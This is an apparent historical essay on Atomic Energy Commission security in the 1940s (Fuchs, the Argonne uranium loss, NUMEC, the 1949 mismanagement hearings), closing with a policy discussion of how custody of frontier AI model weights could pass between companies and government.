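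The claim is much weaker if it covers American secrets wherever they were. Fuchs took what he had learned in two and a half years in the United States to Harwell, and he kept meeting Soviet agents until 1949. If he passed on something from Los Alamos at a London meeting in 1947, the United States lost a secret that year, although the security failure had happened in 1944. Maclean also had access to information at the Commission's headquarters in 1947 and 1948. Anyone who relied on the committee's statement could wrongly conclude that American information had been safe since the summer of 1946.

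### How much time the spies saved

The Joint Committee concluded that Fuchs, Pontecorvo, Greenglass and May had together advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, so on this estimate the test would otherwise have come in early 1951 at the soonest.

The committee reasoned that the Soviets could avoid the Americans' mistakes. The United States had built three kinds of plant to make uranium-235 because it did not know which would work best, and Fuchs had worked on gaseous diffusion, the method that turned out to be far superior. The committee also argued that if the Americans had known early in the war what the Soviets learned by the end of 1945, the American program would have been at least 18 months further ahead by 1951.

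This was an informed guess, because the committee had no Soviet records and could not know which information Soviet scientists had trusted or used. It also counted Pontecorvo, although it had no proof that he had passed on anything before September 1950, a year after the Soviet test. Even with perfect plans, the Soviets would still have had to mine uranium and build factories, and Carr notes that producing the fissionable material is arguably the hardest part of making a bomb.

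Groves and Oppenheimer each thought Fuchs alone might have saved the Soviets a year. William Laurence, a New York Times science reporter who had visited Los Alamos during the war, estimated the time saved at three to ten years.

Historians still regard Fuchs as the most important atomic spy. When a newspaper suggested in 2020 that Seborer had known more, Carr rejected this, partly because Seborer would have known nothing about producing uranium-235 or plutonium. Carr also points to Yuli Khariton, one of the most senior Soviet weapon scientists, who wrote after the Cold War that the Soviet people should be "deeply grateful" to Fuchs. Unlike the American officials, Khariton was in a position to know how useful the information had been.

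Historians have revised their view of Fuchs's role in the Soviet hydrogen bomb much more. In 1950, Laurence and others assumed that he had given away the secret of that bomb too. He did betray the secrets of the April 1946 conference, but the New York Times' *Spy's Role in Soviet H-Bomb Now Discounted* (1990) reported that experts had come to think he taught the Soviets almost nothing about how to make a hydrogen bomb, because the American ideas he passed on were seriously flawed.

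### Whether the transfer made things worse

The wartime spying began years before the transfer, so the transfer did not cause it. The transfer did change who could investigate, because the 1946 Act brought in the FBI, which the Army had kept away from the project's staff.

The transfer also seems unlikely to have hidden the spies. Military codebreakers outside the atomic program had the Soviet cables, and the speed of their work largely determined when the FBI could identify Fuchs. When the FBI needed a paper from 1944, the Commission supplied it, despite the poor state of the files it had inherited.

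An earlier warning had come from Bernard Baruch, who had represented the United States in talks on international control of atomic energy. On 3 February 1947, a month after the transfer and during the hearings on Lilienthal's nomination, the New York Times reported that Baruch had told the Joint Committee behind closed doors that Soviet delegates' phrases and questions suggested they had inside information. He was evidently right, but his account did not point to any particular person. That summer, the politicians and newspapers that attacked the Commission focused mostly on missing papers, fences and suspected Communists at Oak Ridge.

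The transfer may have prolonged Fuchs's spying because the Commission kept the Army's habit of trusting British clearances. On 22 October 1947 a British official in Washington asked Wilson, the General Manager, to clear Fuchs for his visit, and Wilson did so on 7 November. The FBI later found no record that the Commission had asked it to investigate Fuchs or even to check its files for his name. The FBI thought the Commission should have requested an investigation at once, even if the carry-over clause allowed Fuchs to keep his wartime access.

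The FBI had an interest in blaming the Commission, but its point was strong. The Canadian police had seized Halperin's address book in 1946, more than a year before the visit. If the FBI had already indexed the names in it, a routine check might have found Fuchs's name. That would not have proved he was a spy, and MI5 had just watched him for months without finding anything. But the Commission could have refused him entry to the conference, and a second warning might have led the British to investigate him again, almost two years before the cables identified him.

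In February 1950, days after the arrest, Wilson told the FBI that the Commission's policy had been to accept British and Canadian clearances, just as those countries accepted American ones. The next month the FBI suggested to the Attorney General that a foreign government clearing a scientist should also provide a report of its investigation, and that the scientist should fill in a questionnaire that the FBI could see.

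## The uranium missing from Argonne in 1949

Stealing uranium, unlike copying a report, leaves the owner with less of it, so the owner can look for theft by measuring what is left. In February 1949, employees at Argonne discovered that a bottle of uranium was missing from a storage vault. Searchers recovered nearly all of the contents, and the evidence pointed to carelessness rather than theft. The Commission's 79-day delay in telling Congress was harder to excuse than the loss.

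### How material accounting works

Material accounting compares the amount that should be on hand, according to the records, with the amount that people find when they count and weigh it. The Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for*, a glossary entry, gives the standard formula. In plain words it is:

**Unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

The opening and closing figures have to come from physical inventories. Without them, the books can balance for years after material has gone. The Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear Negligence* (2018) reports, for example, that the Energy Department lent out at least a pound of plutonium and 45 pounds of highly enriched uranium that went missing. Until 2004, the department's records listed this material as securely stored.

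For separate items, such as sealed bottles, the formula should give exactly zero. Any other result means someone has made a mistake or an item is missing. Powders, liquids and scrap are harder to account for because staff have to weigh and sample them, and every measurement has some error.

Suppose a laboratory starts the month with 1,000 grams of uranium-235, receives 500 and ships 400. It should have 1,100 grams left, but the staff find only 1,094, so six grams are unaccounted for. If each of the four measurements is typically off by two grams and the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the typical error in the result is the square root of 2² + 2² + 2² + 2², which is four grams. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* calls this combined error "sigma MUF", where MUF stands for material unaccounted for.

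Even if a laboratory had lost nothing, measurement error would produce a gap of six grams or more, in either direction, about once every seven or eight months. A gap of 30 grams would be far too large for such error to explain.

A thief could exploit this by taking three grams a month, which would rarely produce a suspicious monthly balance but would add up to 36 grams after a year. Adding up the twelve balances would probably expose the theft, but only a year after it began. The typical error for the whole year is only about ten grams, because each month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock and most of the stock measurements therefore cancel out of the total.

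Even a large gap does not reveal its own cause. If 30 grams are missing, the formula gives the same answer in all of these cases:

| What happened | Where the 30 grams are | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Miscounting | Still on the shelf, or never delivered | Weighing again and checking the sender's records |
| Process loss | In pipes, filters and scrap | Cleaning out the equipment and measuring the residue |
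| Accidental disposal | In the trash | Searching and analyzing the waste |
| Theft | Outside the laboratory | Finding out who had access, and tracing the material |

The first three checks can take weeks. If the material was stolen, a laboratory that rules out every innocent cause before calling the police may call them too late.

### From the vault to the front page

In its early years, the Commission had its contractors measure and record what they received, produced and removed, and take physical inventories. The General Accounting Office (1967), which audited federal agencies for Congress, wrote that the system was meant to show where in a plant losses occurred.

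Hewlett and Duncan put the contents of the missing bottle at some 289 grams of uranium. News of it spread slowly.

| Date in 1949 | Who learned of the loss | Days since discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Argonne employees | 0 |
| 14 February | The Commission's security officer at Argonne | 7 |
| 21 March | Commission headquarters in Washington | 42 |
| 28 March | The FBI | 49 |
| 13 April | The Commissioners, formally | 65 |
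| 27 April | Senator McMahon, by then chairman of the Joint Committee | 79 |
| 18 May | Readers of the New York *Daily News* | 100 |

Hewlett and Duncan cite two Joint Committee hearings and a letter from Lilienthal for this chronology, so it is based largely on what the Commission told Congress. But the dates are easier to believe because they embarrassed the Commission.

The Commission's Chicago office assumed at first that someone had misplaced the bottle or emptied it into a can of metal awaiting recovery. It assigned one technician to find the uranium. The office told Washington five weeks after the security officer heard of the loss, and a week after that it asked the FBI to investigate.

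The *Daily News* ran the story, by the freelance writer William Bradford Huie, under the headline "Atom Bomb Uranium Vanishes." As soon as Lilienthal reached his office, he telephoned the deputy general manager for details and learned that the story was broadly correct.

### How much uranium-235 the bottle held

The bottle held far less uranium than a bomb needs, although the headline suggested that enough for one had vanished. Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, and enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Hewlett and Duncan give the weight of the uranium in the bottle, 289 grams, but not its enrichment, so it contained at most 289 grams of uranium-235.

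The Center for Public Integrity estimates that a bomb needs at least nine pounds of highly enriched uranium, or about 4,100 grams. Even if the bottle had contained pure uranium-235, a thief would have needed more than fourteen such bottles. Today the Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies its controls for material of "moderate strategic significance" to amounts above 1,000 grams of uranium-235, in uranium enriched to at least 20 percent, and the bottle held less than a third of that amount.

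The bottle held too little uranium for a bomb, but even a small amount could have been useful to a foreign government. Scientists could analyze a sample to learn how far the Americans had enriched it, and Allan Nunn May had given samples of uranium to a Soviet officer in 1945. A possible theft was therefore worth investigating promptly.

### The search through the waste

Finding the uranium was slow because Argonne also had uranium of other enrichments. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an ordinary chemical test could detect uranium in a can of scrap, but identifying it as the missing uranium required careful laboratory analysis.

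Suppose a recovery can holds 1,000 grams of uranium, 10 percent of it uranium-235, and someone adds 200 grams of uranium that is 50 percent uranium-235. The can now contains 200 grams of uranium-235 in 1,200 grams of uranium, or about 17 percent. An analyst who knows what the can held before can calculate from the change how much was added. If the added uranium had also been 10 percent uranium-235, the percentage would have stayed the same, and the analyst would have to rely on records of the can's weight.

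On the afternoon of 18 May, Wilson told a closed session of the Joint Committee that the Commission had recovered most of the material. More than four grams and the bottle were still missing. If both figures are weights of uranium, the searchers had found about 98 percent of it.

Searchers found the bottle within about two weeks. *Mystery Of Missing Uranium In U.S.A* (1949), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *The Chronicle* (Levin), covers McMahon's announcement of 2 June. The searchers had recovered the bottle, almost empty, from a buried box. Somebody had apparently dumped the contents into a refuse container by mistake. Analysis matched a trace of uranium oxide left on the bottle to the missing uranium.

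An eighth of an ounce, or about 3.5 grams, was still missing. That is close to Wilson's figure, so finding the bottle had done little to reduce the shortage. McMahon hoped the plant at Oak Ridge would extract the rest from the waste it was processing. Searching the atomic refuse for the last few grams was itself a health risk, and the people doing it had to wear gas masks and other protection.

Wilson and Williams had assured the committee on 18 May that nobody had stolen anything. Senator Knowland could not understand how the Commission could be certain where any of its material was. His doubt was reasonable, because recovering 98 percent could not prove what had happened to the other 2 percent, and a thief could in principle have kept four grams and thrown the rest away.

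But a thief able to take the whole bottle had little reason to leave nearly all of its contents in the trash, and some uranium would normally stay behind in the waste after processing. The matching residue also pointed to an accident, because it tied the bottle in the buried box to the missing uranium. McMahon attributed the loss to "carelessness and negligence," which fits the evidence much better than espionage does.

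### The complaint that uranium was lost

The amount lost was small and most of it was recovered, but the way it disappeared was worrying. Someone had let a bottle of fissionable material leave a vault and end up in the garbage. A laboratory that required a signature for every bottle could have asked the last person who signed for it. Argonne either had no such rule or had one that failed, and a thief could have used the same gap.

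This loss is also harder to blame on the Army than the missing papers of 1947 were. Hewlett and Duncan do not give a date for the disposal, but the Commission had been in charge for 25 months when employees noticed the uranium was missing. In Hewlett and Duncan's account, Lilienthal did not try to blame his predecessors.

To the laboratory's credit, its own employees discovered the loss and reported it, whereas the 1946 theft of papers from Los Alamos was discovered only through a tip to the FBI. But the publicity gave people a reason to avoid this kind of work. Zinn, Argonne's director, recognized that some people would always believe spies had taken the uranium. A scientist at Oak Ridge asked to give up all duties connected with recovering plutonium because he feared for his reputation, not his health. If conscientious people avoid the jobs in which losses are discovered, the accounting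 gets worse.

### The complaint that the reporting was slow

The Commission had a much weaker defense here. Representative Sterling Cole called the delay between discovery and action inexcusable, and Lilienthal admitted to a Senate subcommittee that far too much time had passed before anyone called the FBI. At the time, Hickenlooper was preparing a much broader attack on Lilienthal's management.

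Laboratories misplace bottles, and the FBI could not investigate every one, so a short search before raising the alarm was reasonable. That might excuse the first week, when the news stayed inside Argonne. For the next five weeks, the Chicago office knew that a bottle was missing from a vault and that the search would depend on slow laboratory work. The same reasoning does not excuse this longer delay, because the office could have told Washington and the FBI while the technician kept looking.

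Chicago was responsible for only part of the delay. By the time the Commission told McMahon, headquarters had known for 37 of the 79 days, and the Commissioners had formally known for two weeks. The Commissioners had a legal duty to keep the Joint Committee informed, and they could have reported the uranium missing without knowing where it was.

The innocent explanation turned out to be right, but nobody could have known that in February. A spy who had taken the bottle would have had seven weeks to get it out of the country before the FBI started looking.

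### The much larger shortfall at NUMEC

In the 1960s the Commission faced a loss of uranium that it could not trace. The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC), a private company in Apollo, Pennsylvania, processed uranium for reactor fuel. In the spring of 1965, as it prepared to close out a large contract, NUMEC could not account for some of its enriched uranium. The Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* puts the missing amount at more than 200 pounds of weapons-grade material.

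*Enough For Six Bombs*, a New Zealand Press Association report from September 1966, apparently describes the same loss. It says that a Commission contractor had lost 100 kilograms, and that investigators attributed this to the normal process of making fuel rods.

The General Accounting Office published the figures for this formula, covering the plant's whole history up to the end of 1966. NUMEC had started with no uranium-235, received about 21,750 kilograms, shipped 19,865 and had 1,625 on hand. That left about 260 kilograms, at least 900 times as much uranium-235 as the Argonne bottle could have held.

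The 260 kilograms were only 1.2 percent of what the plant had received. When a plant handles that much material, a small measurement error can hide a dangerous amount. A scale that consistently read 0.1 percent too high could have added about 22 kilograms to the recorded receipts, which is more than one bomb would need, going by the press association's figures.

Process loss was also a plausible explanation for NUMEC's missing uranium. The company described one job with a large loss as "an extremely dirty and dusty process," and in 1967 about half of the plant's uranium inventory was in scrap. But its records did not show which jobs, parts of the plant or periods the losses came from. NUMEC's investigators had to explain years of losses spread over many jobs, while the searchers at Argonne were looking for the contents of one bottle, with a known enrichment.

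The auditors blamed the Commission too. In 1955 the Commission had decided to rely on private companies to guard the material well because it was valuable, they were financially responsible for it, and the law punished theft severely. Its inspectors repeatedly found faults in NUMEC's system, but the Commission mostly responded with suggestions. It abandoned this approach in May 1966, and the following January it approved rules that would require certain companies to adopt written procedures and take inventory at least once a year.

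The Commission found no evidence of theft but could not rule it out. The General Accounting Office reviewed the case again in 1978, but the CIA and the FBI refused to give it documents, and it wrote that it "cannot say whether or not there was a diversion." Two former officials of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Victor Gilinsky and Roger Mattson, concluded in 2010 that circumstantial evidence supported the theory that the uranium had gone to Israel. Mattson called for an end to the secrecy of the FBI and the CIA, whose files might contain evidence missing from the plant's records.

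## The congressional charge of "incredible mismanagement"

On 22 May 1949, four days after the New York *Daily News* revealed that uranium was missing from Argonne, Senator Hickenlooper accused Lilienthal of "incredible mismanagement" and demanded his resignation. The Joint Committee spent the summer investigating the charge and cleared the Commission. Democrats supported the verdict and most Republicans opposed it. The evidence showed some bad management, especially in the reporting of the lost uranium and the control of building costs at Hanford, but much less than Hickenlooper had alleged.

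### What Hickenlooper had to prove

A breach, such as a soldier taking secret photographs home, does not prove mismanagement, which is a judgment about how people run an organization. A well-run laboratory can lose a bottle of uranium, and a laboratory can go for years without losing anything even if it is badly run.

To prove mismanagement, Hickenlooper had to show that the Commission's managers knew about a problem, or should have known, and failed to do what competent managers would have done. He also had to connect the failure to Lilienthal, since he told the committee that his inquiry concerned the "administrative direction and policies of Mr. Lilienthal." A technician's mistake at Argonne would help him only if he could trace it to the way Lilienthal ran the Commission.

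The two sides also judged the Commission by different standards. The Commission's defenders compared the program with its condition in January 1947, when it had few usable bombs and was losing its staff. Almost any competent manager would have looked good by that measure. Hickenlooper held the Commission to the letter of the 1946 Act, and sometimes to a standard that no large organization could meet.

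Some of the best evidence of poor management had come from the Commission's own advisers. In June 1948 its General Advisory Committee criticized its organization and its handling of research and secrecy. According to Hewlett and Duncan, Oppenheimer wrote to Lilienthal that the members were as unanimous about the Commission's shortcomings as nine people could ever be on a single subject. In August, Wilson reorganized the agency, putting one executive in charge of each of its main programs: production, research, reactors and weapons. By April 1949 Oppenheimer was telling the Joint Committee that the advisers were satisfied.

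But on security the advisers and Hickenlooper wanted opposite things. The advisers thought the Commission was too timid, and Oppenheimer said it should have the courage to take a reasonable risk in an individual's favor. If Lilienthal had followed that advice more closely, Hickenlooper would have had more to object to.

### The Communist student

The dispute over fellowships began a year before the hearings. The Commission paid for young scientists' advanced training, and the National Research Council, an independent scientific body, chose the fellows. Those who worked with restricted data needed a clearance. The others had no access to secrets, so the 1946 Act did not require the FBI to investigate them.

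In June 1948 Lilienthal learned that one applicant had a record of Communist Party membership. He, Pike, Bacher and Waymack agreed that the Commission should award the fellowship anyway. Strauss, who had missed the meeting, objected when he read the minutes. He argued that fellowships were limited and that the Commission might later want to employ the people it had trained, so a student who could never get a clearance would be taking the place of one who could. This was a reasonable point about spending public money, even if no secret was at risk.

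Hickenlooper asked for an explanation on 30 July and waited 73 days for an answer. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1949), he later said the Commission had agreed to investigate all applicants but stopped after covering a fifth of them.

In May 1949, newspapers reported that Hans Freistadt, a physics student at the University of North Carolina and an avowed Communist, had a fellowship worth $1,600. The Joint Committee opened hearings on the fellowships on 16 May. Representative Charles Elston of Ohio asked Lilienthal whether he would keep a Communist in school at the government's expense. Time magazine reported that Lilienthal answered, "I would."

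Lilienthal argued that the country would get the most from its money by choosing fellows on scientific merit, and that political tests would threaten academic freedom. The president of the National Academy of Sciences added that FBI reports inevitably included hearsay and would deter sensitive applicants. Hickenlooper replied that private foundations could educate almost anyone they liked, but the government should not pay to teach atomic science to people it could not employ.

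Lilienthal soon had to give way. The National Research Council's representatives defended the policy at first but then backed down. The Federation of American Scientists admitted that scientists had given Lilienthal virtually no support. The Commission announced that it would require all fellows to take a loyalty oath and sign an affidavit that they were not Communists. Freistadt lost his fellowship, and The Harvard Crimson's *Firing Fought in New York; U.N.C. Imposes New Oath* reports that he also lost his teaching job on 24 May.

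Freistadt's fellowship gave him no secrets, so it was not a security breach. It was awarded under a lawful policy that many members of Congress disliked. Lilienthal's failure was political. He had recognized in June 1948 that the decision would be dangerous unless the Commission explained it publicly, but eleven months later he still had few allies ready to defend it.

### The missing uranium

The loss at Argonne was the most damaging item at first. The *Daily News* story appeared on the third day of the fellowship hearings, and Hickenlooper demanded Lilienthal's resignation later that week. The slow reporting was a management failure, and Lilienthal had already admitted it.

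The suggestion of espionage did not last, because the FBI found no evidence of it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Supplement to FAS Newsletter* (1949), which reviewed the charges one by one, called the uranium story the high point of Hickenlooper's case. The federation was campaigning on the Commission's side, but its judgment fits the course of the hearings.

### Early access for 3,280 people

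On 2 June Hickenlooper said Lilienthal had given 3,280 people access to restricted data before the FBI investigated them. According to the Chronicle (Levin), he called this "brazen effrontery" and a violation of the 1946 Act.

Lilienthal answered that these emergency clearances were "calculated risks" that kept the program moving at full speed. Representative Henry Jackson pointed out that Hickenlooper had known about the practice for two years and had chaired the committee for part of that time. Another member, Melvin Price, said that the Military Liaison Committee had agreed to it. These replies showed that the Commission had not hidden the practice, but did not establish that it was legal.

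The Act's emergency exception covered only the Commission's own staff, and the newspaper did not report how many of the 3,280 worked for contractors. If many did, Hickenlooper had a serious legal argument. Even if they were all Commission employees, thousands of appointments were hard to describe as emergencies. The Commission could reply that waiting for the FBI would have left important jobs empty. As late as September 1949, scientists complained that clearances took an average of 60 days.

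The risk was probably smaller than the number suggests. At the rate Alexander and Finley had forecast in 1947, about eleven of the 3,280 would have had derogatory information in their files, and most of those eleven would probably not have been spies. But a single spy in the wrong job could do enormous damage, so the Commission needed to show the public that it had chosen carefully whom to admit early and what they could see, which it could not do with the total alone.

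### Isotopes sent abroad

The Commission sold or gave radioactive isotopes to foreign laboratories, which used them mainly as tracers in medicine and research. Hickenlooper charged that shipments to Norway and other European countries violated the Act in fact or in spirit. Strauss, who had opposed the exports inside the Commission, gave him some support.

Oppenheimer and other experts testified that the shipments revealed nothing important about atomic energy. The Charlotte News reported that on 13 June Oppenheimer also read the committee a statement by nine of the Commission's scientific advisers, who called its program "sound and forward looking." The State Department, the Defense Department and the Military Liaison Committee had not objected to the exports. Strauss's dissent showed that a reasonable person could oppose the policy, but a four-to-one vote on a disputed question is weak evidence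 of mismanagement.

### The cost overrun at Hanford

Hickenlooper's criticism of Hanford was much stronger. The Commission wanted to move some plutonium shaping out of Los Alamos, and General Electric began building a plant for it at Hanford. After visiting Los Alamos, the company's engineers thought they could easily turn the laboratory's technique into a factory process. But plutonium is highly toxic, so the building needed elaborate ventilation and carefully controlled air pressure. Repeated design changes delayed construction, and the estimated cost rose from nearly $9 million to more than $20 million.

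Wilson warned General Electric about its spending on 19 February 1949. Bacher visited Hanford soon afterward and told the other Commissioners that the site was in trouble. When they asked what controls there were on the money, Williams, who oversaw production, had no satisfactory answer. The Commission's manager at Hanford seemed to have trouble even getting information from the company.

Lilienthal decided that the estimates had been badly bungled but there was no scandal. Hewlett and Duncan agree that there had been inefficiency and confusion about who was responsible, and note that Commission officials in both Hanford and Washington had accepted the faulty figures.

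Hickenlooper accepted the company's explanation of why the plant cost more, but he wanted to know why the Commission's system had let the cost climb for so long before anyone noticed. That was the right question, because a difficult new process can excuse a high cost but not a failure to track it. It also concerned the management of the whole agency, unlike the loss of one bottle.

He also accused the Commission of waste at Oak Ridge, where it had gone ahead with a gas pipeline over the objections of the Joint Committee and Tennessee's coal operators. The Commission wanted the pipeline in case a coal strike threatened to shut down the uranium plant, and it presented figures showing that cheaper fuel would repay the cost over ten years or more. On that evidence, the pipeline was a sensible precaution.

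### Staff turnover

Hickenlooper listed senior officials and scientists who had left after a short time and argued that they were dissatisfied with Lilienthal's management. Lilienthal said it was hard to keep first-rate people in secret government work. He also joked that some employees had left to have babies, which might be evidence of mismanagement, "but not on the part of the Commission."

The Commission's overall staff turnover was unremarkable. It lost 36.9 percent of its employees in 1948, compared with 33.3 percent for the federal government and 54.8 percent for manufacturing. But these rates included typists and guards, while Hickenlooper was asking about top officials. Two of the five original Commissioners and the first director of research had left by the time of the hearings. His concern about continuity was reasonable, but he did not show that Lilienthal had driven them away.

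### Three months of hearings

Lilienthal tried to take the initiative on 25 May with an open letter challenging the Joint Committee to investigate the Commission's whole "stewardship" of weapons, production, research and security. A broad inquiry suited him because he could set the program's achievements against its mistakes. Truman supported him and thought the attack was political, since Hickenlooper faced an election in 1950. Vandenberg, who had helped save Lilienthal's nomination in 1947, was less friendly. He thought Hickenlooper's charge was too broad but had enough truth to be useful.

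The hearings on the charge opened on 26 May in a Senate room full of lights and cameras. Hickenlooper read his questions from recipe cards he kept in his jacket. After the first week, Time wrote that he was beginning to look more like the defendant than the prosecutor.

He had particular trouble with the personnel cases. To show that the Commission had cleared people it should have refused, he wanted to discuss individual files in public, replacing names with letters and leaving out identifying details. But whether a clearance was sound depended on those details, including the person's job, what secrets it involved, and how old and reliable the allegations were.

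Suppose Hickenlooper said that the Commission had cleared "Mr. B," who had once belonged to a suspect organization. Nobody could judge the decision from so little information. If Hickenlooper added that B ran a chemistry group at Oak Ridge and had joined the organization as a student in 1936, B's colleagues would recognize him, and the committee would have exposed him without a trial.

The full committee refused to examine about twenty such cases publicly and reviewed them in closed session. This protected the people concerned, but the public never saw the evidence on one of Hickenlooper's most serious charges. People had to rely on the committee's conclusions, on which its members disagreed.

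The Commission presented its case over four days in July. General McCormack said that weapons production, virtually at a standstill in 1947, was now on a "stable basis." An executive of Bell Telephone Laboratories who had spent 18 days surveying Los Alamos called it a very good organization. Lilienthal conceded that there was bound to be some "carelessness or stupidity or negligence" among 60,000 employees. Many of the favorable witnesses worked for the Commission, advised it or held its contracts, so they were not impartial, but they knew the program well, and Hickenlooper found few comparable experts to contradict them.

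By late summer the press had moved on to spy cases, and committee members often missed sessions. Some were busy with an inquiry into the B-36, the Air Force's giant new bomber. At the last session, on 25 August, Senator Tom Connally said that the investigation had "started out like a B-36, but wound up like a single-seater." The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy published the record as *Investigation into United States atomic energy project* (1949), in 23 parts and more than 1,200 pages.

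### The majority and minority reports

On 6 October the committee voted along party lines to end the inquiry, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949). Several Republicans had already called the draft report a whitewash. *Time* reported that the committee's ten Democrats supported the final version and six of its eight Republicans voted against it.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's 87-page majority report, *Investigation into Atomic Energy Commission* (1949), credited the Commission with a growing stockpile and successful tests of better weapons in 1948. It found no cause to condemn the Commission's security procedures in the cases it had examined, and it accepted the isotope exports. But it criticized the Commission for taking far too long to discover the Hanford overrun. The majority attributed this partly to the new partnership between government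 and industry, and expected better cost accounting to prevent a repeat.

Hickenlooper's three-page minority report said that the Commission should have made more progress on weapons and had sometimes been leisurely and indecisive. It also called security "loosely administered" and management "inadequate." The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy published it on 26 October with separate views by Representative Carl Hinshaw, a California Republican.

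The majority gave much more evidence, but as Democrats they had a political interest in defending a Democratic president's appointee. The minority said it relied partly on secret information, which outsiders could not check. The minority's conclusion was also milder than the original charge of "incredible mismanagement", which was not a fair description of the Commission as a whole. "Inadequate" was a defensible description of the controls at Hanford and the reporting from Argonne.

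When Senator Harry Cain of Washington proposed returning the atomic program to military control, Hickenlooper opposed him, as did McMahon, Vandenberg and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson.

### New rules and Lilienthal's departure

Congress had acted on the fellowships before the committee reached its conclusion. Senator Joseph O'Mahoney of Wyoming attached an amendment to the Commission's appropriation, and the Senate passed it by voice vote on 2 August. The Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949) of 9 August printed its terms, which barred the Commission from paying for a fellowship for anyone who advocated overthrowing the government by force or belonged to an organization that did. The Commission also had to refuse anyone whom, after an FBI investigation, it had reasonable grounds to consider disloyal. An earlier draft had left that judgment to the Attorney General.

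The amendment became law, and by October the FBI had to investigate even fellows in non-secret work. This went well beyond the oath and affidavit the Commission had accepted in May. Oppenheimer's committee had said it was "horrified" at the prospect of extending such methods to young people with no access to secrets. The rule also added to the FBI's caseload when applicants for secret work were already waiting two months.

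O'Mahoney's other amendment dealt more directly with a proven weakness. Certain construction projects costing more than $500,000 would need approval from the Director of the Bureau of the Budget if they were not in the budget or went over it. If a project's expected cost rose more than 15 percent above the original estimate, the Commission had to submit a detailed report. The Commission would have had to report on the Hanford plant once its estimate passed about $10.4 million, roughly half the figure it eventually reached.

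The hearings left Lilienthal exhausted, and Hewlett and Duncan describe the Commission afterward as "confused and cautious." The hearings were probably one reason he left, but not the only one. He decided to resign in the autumn, during an intense argument within the government over whether to build a hydrogen bomb, and stepped down in February 1950. Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 4* notes that his successor was Gordon Dean, a lawyer who had once been McMahon's partner.

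Hickenlooper kept up the pressure on those who stayed. Time reported that he was threatening to hold up the renomination of Pike, the acting chairman and the last of the original Commissioners.

### What the committee did not know

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four days after the last hearing. An American weather plane over the North Pacific picked up radioactivity from the explosion, and on 19 September a panel of scientists concluded that it had probably come from a bomb. Truman told the public on 23 September. The test came sooner than most American experts had predicted.

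Both reports therefore appeared after the American monopoly had ended. News of the Soviet test made the minority's complaint about slow progress on weapons seem more urgent, but the test did not show that the Commission had been slow or had lost any secrets. The best-known Soviet spies had stolen American information while the Army ran the program.

The public still did not know that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had given away the design of the bomb. British police did not arrest him until February 1950. The committee had spent the summer discussing a bottle of uranium and a student with no access to secrets, and had not been able to examine Fuchs's case.

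Hickenlooper had complained that the Commission gave people access before the FBI investigated them. He did not know how close this complaint came to the Fuchs case. Wilson had apparently approved Fuchs's visit in 1947 without asking for an investigation.

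## How custody of frontier AI can pass between companies and governments

Companies own the leading American AI models, whereas the government already owned the bombs and plants it transferred to civilian control in 1947. The government would need a law, a purchase or an agreement to take custody of the models. By early December 2026 the White House had voluntary safety commitments from six companies, and members of Congress had drafted bills that would put government evaluators inside AI developers or let officials block a model's release. The companies would keep their models under all of these measures.

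### What would change hands

The core of an AI model is its weights, the numbers that training produces, which developers store as files. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the files and enough suitable chips can run the model without the developer's knowledge and retrain it to remove its safeguards.

A company that hands over a model's weights normally sends a copy. It still has the model unless it deletes all its own copies, and the recipient cannot confirm the deletion by examining the files it received. Suppose a company has two copies in data centers, three in backups and one on a testing team's server. It sends a copy to a government agency and deletes five of its own, but forgets the one on the testing server. The agency then wrongly believes it has the only copy.

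With the training code and data, the new holder could build the next model as well as run the current one. Some of the data may be licensed from publishers or taken from users' conversations, and the company may have no right to pass it on. Unpublished methods are harder to list, because a better way of training a model may fit in a paragraph and researchers may never have written parts of it down.

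Developers often rent their computers from cloud companies, so a government that took over a developer might get a lease and not the machines. It would also have to replace the passwords, encryption keys and permissions that determine who can open the weights, because a former employee could still reach them through a single forgotten account.

Staff can refuse to move when custody changes. A government project that required clearances could also lose researchers who are foreign citizens, and anyone who left for a rival would take unpublished methods with them.

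### Four routes

Custody could move in at least four ways. The details would depend on the law or contract, but responsibility would probably be divided roughly as follows.

| Route | Who would hold the weights | Who would answer for a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Full nationalization | A government agency | The agency |
| Government-led project run by contractors | The government would own them, but a contractor might store and run them | The agency to Congress and the public; the contractor under its contract |
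| Government staff inside companies | The company | The company, and the government for its own staff |
| Return of a government model to private hands | The company that received it, and the agency if it kept copies | The agency for leaks before the transfer; after it, whichever holder lost its copy |

Full nationalization would make it clearest who is responsible, but a president could not easily do it alone. In 1952 Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to do so without Congress. Congress could pass a law to take over an AI developer, but the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners just compensation.

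If an engineer at a contractor copied the weights, the agency could blame the company for hiring the engineer, and the company could blame the agency for approving the security plan. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, warns that legal protections written for makers of traditional weapons can shield AI companies when their models fail, even over risks they should have anticipated. A contract would therefore need to settle in advance who pays for a leak. It would also need to specify whether the company could keep selling its own version of the model, which would leave two organizations guarding much the same secret.

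Placing government staff inside companies would change the least. The same proposal notes that the Pentagon already stations Defense Contract Management Agency staff in contractors' plants to oversee work as it happens. It recommends independent examiners for AI developers, modeled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants.

For most tests, a company could let examiners send the model questions and read its answers, as customers do, without giving them a copy of the weights. To find out how easily someone could remove the safeguards, examiners would have to retrain the model, which requires deeper access, but the company could still keep the weights on its own machines. Deeper access would make the tests more informative, but each examiner who had it would add to the risk of a leak.

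Returning a government model to private hands could expose secrets if the model learned from classified documents. Nobody can reliably find and remove one secret from a model's weights the way an official can black out a paragraph in a report. The agency might do better to hand over its training methods and let the company train a new model on unclassified data.

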